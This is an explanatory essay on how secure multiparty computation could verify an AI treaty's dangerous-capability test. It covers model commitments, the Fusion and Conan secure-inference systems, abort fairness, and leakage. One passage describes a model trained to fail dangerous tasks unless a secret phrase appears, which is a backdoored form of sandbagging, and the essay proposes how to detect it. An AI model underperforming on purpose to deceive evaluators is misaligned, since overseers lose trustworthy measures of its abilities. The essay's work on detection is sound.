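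Better cryptography inside the test cannot stop a cheater from submitting a false input, because even the ideal official accepts any input a cheater sends. *MPC with Friends and Foes*, by Alon, Omri and Paskin-Cherniavsky, explains that a cheater can still choose its input in a stricter version of the ideal world, where it cannot block the result.

A prover that owns a newer model can dishonestly enter an older one instead. To the verifier, this looks the same as an honest prover entering the only model it owns, because both run the same software on the same weights. Any protocol that rejected the dishonest prover would also have to reject the honest one. The verifier needs evidence from outside the test to tell them apart.

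The verifier can substitute its input too. If it entered 100 easy exam questions instead of dangerous tasks, a harmless model might answer all of them and appear to break the treaty. The prover therefore needs some assurance that the tasks are dangerous. For example, experts from other countries could read them and sign a commitment to the approved list, and the protocol could reject any other list. The verifier would then have to trust those experts not to show the tasks to the prover.

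### Committing to a model before the test

The states can require the prover to commit to its model before the test and have the protocol check that the model it enters matches the commitment. Then the prover can't retrain the model after learning something about the tasks, or use one model for the test and another for a later inspection. But it can still commit to the older model.

The treaty can make this harder by requiring early commitments. One possible rule that Cankaya lists would make states register every saved version of a model, during and after training, by giving an independent body a commitment to each version without revealing the version itself. The rule also covers scaffolding, the software that gives a model tools and instructions. Scaffolding matters because the same weights might complete 30 tasks alone and 62 with good tools.

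If the verifier can choose any registered model for the test, the prover cannot offer only its weakest one. But the prover can still leave its strongest model off the register, and no commitment scheme can reveal a model the prover never committed to.

### Proving that the model is good enough

Two systems for commercial secure inference try to stop a company from using a poor model. Dong and colleagues designed one of them, Fusion, after noting that even maliciously secure protocols cannot force a server to use a high-quality model. The client shuffles several copies of each secret question together with public questions whose correct answers it already knows. It accepts the results only if the model does well enough on the public questions and gives the same answer to every copy of a secret one.

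If the client has *R* secret questions, *B* copies of each and *T* public questions, with *T* at least as large as *B*, a server that cannot tell the questions apart can falsify an answer undetected with a probability of at most

*R* / C(*RB* + *T*, *B*),

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* items from *n*. For a test with 100 secret tasks, six copies of each and 100 public tasks, the model would have to run 700 times. To change one answer safely, the prover would have to pick out exactly the six copies of one task, and its chance of success would be less than one in a trillion. The model would also have to give the same answer every time it saw the same task, which language models do only if both sides fix the settings that make their answers vary.

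Fusion runs the model itself under a semi-honest protocol, which is a serious weakness. *Conan* (Chen, Li et al., 2025) describes how a server could steal the client's secrets under such a protocol and still return correct answers. Between layers, a garbled circuit is supposed to hide each intermediate value from the server behind a random number the client chooses. In some protocols, the server writes this circuit, so it can make both keys for each bit of the random number stand for 0. The server then sees the real value, finishes the calculation without encryption and adjusts its final share so that the client gets the right answer.

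Fusion checks only the answers, so it would not detect this. In the treaty test, the prover could learn about the secret tasks. It could probably also recognise the six copies of a task and give them all the same wrong answer. The one-in-a-trillion figure would then no longer hold, because it assumes that the prover cannot tell the questions apart.

Conan, the system that Chen and colleagues propose, avoids this problem with a protocol that is secure against a malicious server. It has two stages:

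1. The server commits to its model and proves in zero knowledge that this model reaches the claimed accuracy on test questions chosen by the client.
2. The client and server run secure inference on the client's secret questions, and the protocol checks that the server uses the committed model.

The same secret tags connect the two stages. As in Muse, the party the protocol trusts chooses the key, but here that party is the client. To use a different weight in the second stage, the server would have to guess the new tag, and its chance of success is about one in a trillion.

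In tests on two small image classifiers, the first stage took less than 75 seconds. Classifying one image in the second stage took about 11 seconds with a two-layer network and 76 seconds with a seven-layer one over a simulated long-distance link. Chen and colleagues argue that the method also works for transformers, but they did not test one, and they expect the complicated non-linear functions to add a lot of overhead.

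Both systems still trust the client to follow the protocol. In Conan, the client writes the garbled circuits, so a dishonest verifier in that role could write one that leaks information about the prover's weights. Two rival states would need to repeat Conan's two stages with a protocol secure against both sides.

An accuracy check also works better for testing a company than for verifying a treaty. A company that submits a cheap model will probably fail a test of general ability, but the prover in the treaty test could train its best model to fail only the dangerous tasks. That model could do very well on the public questions and still score 30 on the secret ones. The proof sets a minimum standard for the committed model, which rules out some crude substitutes, but it cannot show that the prover uses that model.

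### Connecting the commitment to the data centre

The verifier needs physical evidence that the prover uses the committed model. It can use network taps to sample the data centre's real work, then have those samples re-run on the committed model. If the prover committed to an older model but uses a stronger one for its own work, the outputs should differ.

Two similar models may sometimes produce the same text, so Cankaya suggests that the records could also include hashes of the numbers calculated inside the model, which would differ even when the text did not. The prover would then have to either run the older model throughout the monitored data centre, and lose the benefit of the stronger one there, or risk detection.

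A prover could try to avoid this by using the same weights for both purposes, after training the strong model to fail dangerous tasks unless the instructions contain a secret phrase. The verifier's tasks would not contain the phrase, so the model would score 30, and re-execution would confirm that the data centre runs the same model. But the phrase would appear in the records of the prover's real work. The states could therefore have the secure room repeat some of the secret tasks with instructions from those records and see whether the score rises.

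The prover could also run the stronger model in an undeclared data centre. Nothing connects that building to the test, so the verifier would have to find it through inspections, intelligence or whistleblowers. Cryptography can hold the prover to a registered model, and monitoring hardware can connect that model to the declared servers. The treaty has to define which models and software the prover must register.

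### Stopping before the other side gets its result

A state can also break off the protocol once it has learned the result. Cleve (1986) proved in *Limits on the Security of Coin Flips* that this problem has no general solution when two parties do not trust each other. He studied the simple task of exchanging messages to agree on a random bit.

Suppose the two states use such a protocol to decide which of two data centres the inspectors will visit. At every round, each state can calculate the bit it would announce if the other stopped responding. These two bits are independent before the first message but should match by the end, so at some point the messages must bring them into agreement.

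A cheating prover can exploit this by calculating its current bit in some round. If the bit selects the site the prover prefers, the prover sends one more message and then stops. Otherwise, it stops immediately. The verifier then has to choose a bit using only the messages it has received, and these make the prover's preferred site slightly more likely.

For a protocol with *r* rounds, Cleve defines 4*r* + 1 cheating strategies of this kind, some for each party, and proves that at least one of them shifts the honest party's bit by at least

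ε / (4*r* + 1),

where ½ + ε is the probability that two honest parties agree. If honest parties always agree, ε is ½. A protocol with 10 rounds then has a bias of at least 1.2 percentage points, and one with 100 rounds at least 0.12 points. Beimel, Omri and Orlov, in *Protocols for Multiparty Coin Toss With Dishonest Majority*, note that the limit applies to larger groups too whenever at least half the parties may be malicious.

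Cleve proved that two parties cannot toss a perfectly fair coin, which rules out a general method for fair computation between them. If such a method existed, each state could enter a random bit and calculate whether the two bits were equal, and the answer would be a perfectly fair coin toss.

A bias of a tenth of a percentage point would hardly matter when choosing an inspection site. The treaty score is a harder problem because the states learn it all at once, when they exchange their final shares, rather than gradually over many rounds. During that exchange, one state can have the whole score while the other still has a random-looking number.

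If the prover gets the score first, it can see that the score is 62 and stop before the verifier gets it. If the verifier gets it first, it can stop and claim that the score was 70, and the prover will have no result to disprove this. The treaty therefore has to cover both cases. Its terms could be that a score counts as evidence only if both states have completed the test, and that the prover must repeat an unfinished test or admit inspectors. A prover would then gain little by stopping, and a verifier could not use a score it had withheld from the prover.

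Wang and colleagues achieve fairness with the help of a semi-honest third party. If a server refuses to reveal its share, the third party combines its own share with an honest server's, so the others still get the result. However, two states with one server each could not use this design safely.

### Finding out who stopped the test

Protocols that tolerate a dishonest majority usually let any participant force everyone to stop. *Efficient constant-round mpc with identifiable abort and public verifiability* (Baum, Orsini and colleagues) points out that in many current protocols the culprit can remain anonymous. *Secure Multi-Party Computation with Identifiable Abort* (Ishai, Ostrovsky and Zikas, 2015) studied a stronger guarantee, in which the honest parties can identify at least one cheater whenever the protocol stops without a result.

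*On Sufficient Oracles for Secure Computation with Identifiable Abort* (Simkin, Siniscalchi and Yakoubov, 2021) describes identifiable abort as the strongest guarantee that protocols can achieve with a dishonest majority. A cheater can still stop the protocol, but the others can identify it and hold it to account. According to *Secure Multiparty Computation with Identifiable Abort via Vindicating Release* (Cohen, Doerner and colleagues), the known methods rely on heavy cryptographic tools and are substantially slower than protocols that stop without identifying the cheater.

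Two states mainly need evidence that outsiders can check. Signed messages can prove that the prover sent a false message, but not that it sent nothing. If the prover says it sent its share and the verifier says the share never arrived, an ally cannot tell who is lying. The states could avoid this dispute by posting their encrypted messages to a computer run by a neutral party, with a deadline for each message. The record would then show which message was missing.

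Even a clear record may not explain what happened, which Cankaya calls the attribution problem. A hash mismatch might result from cheating, a cosmic ray that flipped a bit in memory, or software that misjudged an unusual case. The risk of detection no longer deters a cheater that can blame every mismatch on a malfunction, but false alarms will soon destroy the agreement if the verifier treats every malfunction as a violation. Cankaya cites the mistaken conclusion that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction as a warning against escalating on ambiguous technical evidence.

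False alarms could be common. Cankaya expects a monitoring system to screen millions of pieces of work a day. If the states check one million records a day and honest errors corrupt one in a million, they will see about 30 mismatches in a typical month. About one month in twenty would have 40 or more by chance, so a prover might hide a few deliberate violations among the errors.

Cankaya wants the states to test the system in advance to find out which errors are typical and what causes them. He also wants them to agree on a procedure with increasing levels of disclosure and investigation, which always ends with a decision on whether the cause was an error or deliberate cheating. He leaves the details open and asks what arms control experts could contribute.

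Such a procedure might begin by repeating the failed check on different hardware. If the mismatch came from a random memory error, it should disappear. If it remains, the prover might have to disclose the software settings for that record, then show more of the surrounding records in the secure room, and finally let inspectors examine the server. The treaty would have to set a deadline for each step and specify who makes the final decision. Otherwise, the prover could delay until the evidence was gone.

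### What the agreed result reveals

A protocol can be secure and still reveal more than a state expects, because the definition of security allows each party to learn anything it can work out from its own input and result. Chen and colleagues say attacks that reconstruct a model from its answers are outside the scope of all two-party secure inference protocols, whether or not the client is malicious.

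A model with 7 billion weights at 16 bits each contains 112 billion bits. Each treaty score provides less than seven bits, so even a perfect attack would need about 17 billion tests to reconstruct the weights from scores alone. The verifier can learn about the model's abilities much sooner. For example, to learn whether the model can find flaws in a particular radar system, the verifier could enter that task with 99 impossible ones, and a score of 1 would show that it can.

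Revealing only whether the score is above 50 does not prevent this. The verifier could enter 50 tasks that any model can complete, 49 impossible ones and the radar task. The score would be 51 if the model could complete the radar task and 50 if it could not, so the verifier could tell which was true from the pass or fail result.

The prover can use the same attack if it learns the score. It could enter a model that answers only questions about biology, and the score would tell it roughly how many of the verifier's secret tasks were about biology. Giving the score only to the verifier makes this attack harder, but the prover can then no longer check the result. The prover may still learn something about the score from what the verifier does next, since an accusation implies a high score.

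Changing a model's answers slightly can make the model harder to copy. Dong and colleagues added a defence to Fusion that alters the probabilities in the model's output. It reduced the accuracy of a client's stolen copy by up to 42.7%, and that of the original model by only 1.75%. In a treaty test, a prover that controlled these changes could use them to lower its score, so the states would have to agree on the changes and apply them inside the protocol.

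A limit on the number of tests is simpler. At four tests a year, the scores would reveal fewer than 27 bits in total. But each well-chosen bit can still answer a yes-or-no question, so the prover also needs the outside check on the tasks. Cryptography can enforce the approved list and count the tests, but the states have to decide in the treaty how much they are willing to reveal.

### Secrets passed to an honest third party

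When a third party joins the computation, a cheater can also give secrets to it. Suppose the prover, the verifier and a neutral state use replicated secret sharing. The neutral state lacks one of the three numbers that make up each of the prover's weights, and the verifier has that number. If the verifier sends the missing numbers to the neutral state, the neutral state can read the model.

The third party did not ask for the numbers and may have followed every instruction, so this can happen without the collusion that the protocol assumes will not occur. The usual definition of malicious security does not count this as a breach. Alon and colleagues explain that the definition limits what the cheater learns but not what honest parties learn about one another.

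The prover would have good reason to object, because the verifier might hope that the third party will share the model later, or might find the third party's computers easier to break into. Alon and colleagues warn that someone may corrupt an honest party after the protocol ends and misuse what it learned.

Telling the third party to delete unexpected messages would not solve the problem, because computers do not always erase data reliably and a cheater can hide secrets in the parts of normal messages that it is free to choose. Using a protocol that tolerates more cheaters does not always help either. Alon and colleagues show that some protocols that are secure against a larger number of malicious parties still let a smaller number leak secrets to an honest one.

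They therefore propose a stricter definition, which also protects secrets from honest but curious participants. Suppose a protocol has *m* parties, of which *t* may be malicious and another *h* may be honest but curious. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, the parties can compute any function with this protection, and guarantee that everyone gets the result, only if

2*t* + *h* < *m*.

With one cheater and one curious party, the left side is 3, so the states need at least four parties. An honest majority of two out of three is enough to guarantee the result under the usual definition, but not to also keep secrets from a curious party. In the attack that Alon and colleagues use to prove this, a cheater stops at a carefully chosen round and sends everything it has seen to one of the honest parties. That party then has a better chance than the other honest party of working out the result.

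The two states could keep a single third party if they accept that any participant can stop the test. Alon and colleagues prove that the protocol by Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson gives the stricter kind of privacy when it is allowed to stop and name a cheater. With such a protocol, the states can split each secret into three shares that are all needed to read it, so the verifier and the third party could not learn the prover's weights by combining their shares.

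To guarantee a result, the states have to find a second neutral party or rely on physical controls. They could keep the third party's computer in a guarded room with no outside connection, let it send out only the agreed result, and destroy its memory after the test while inspectors from both states watch.
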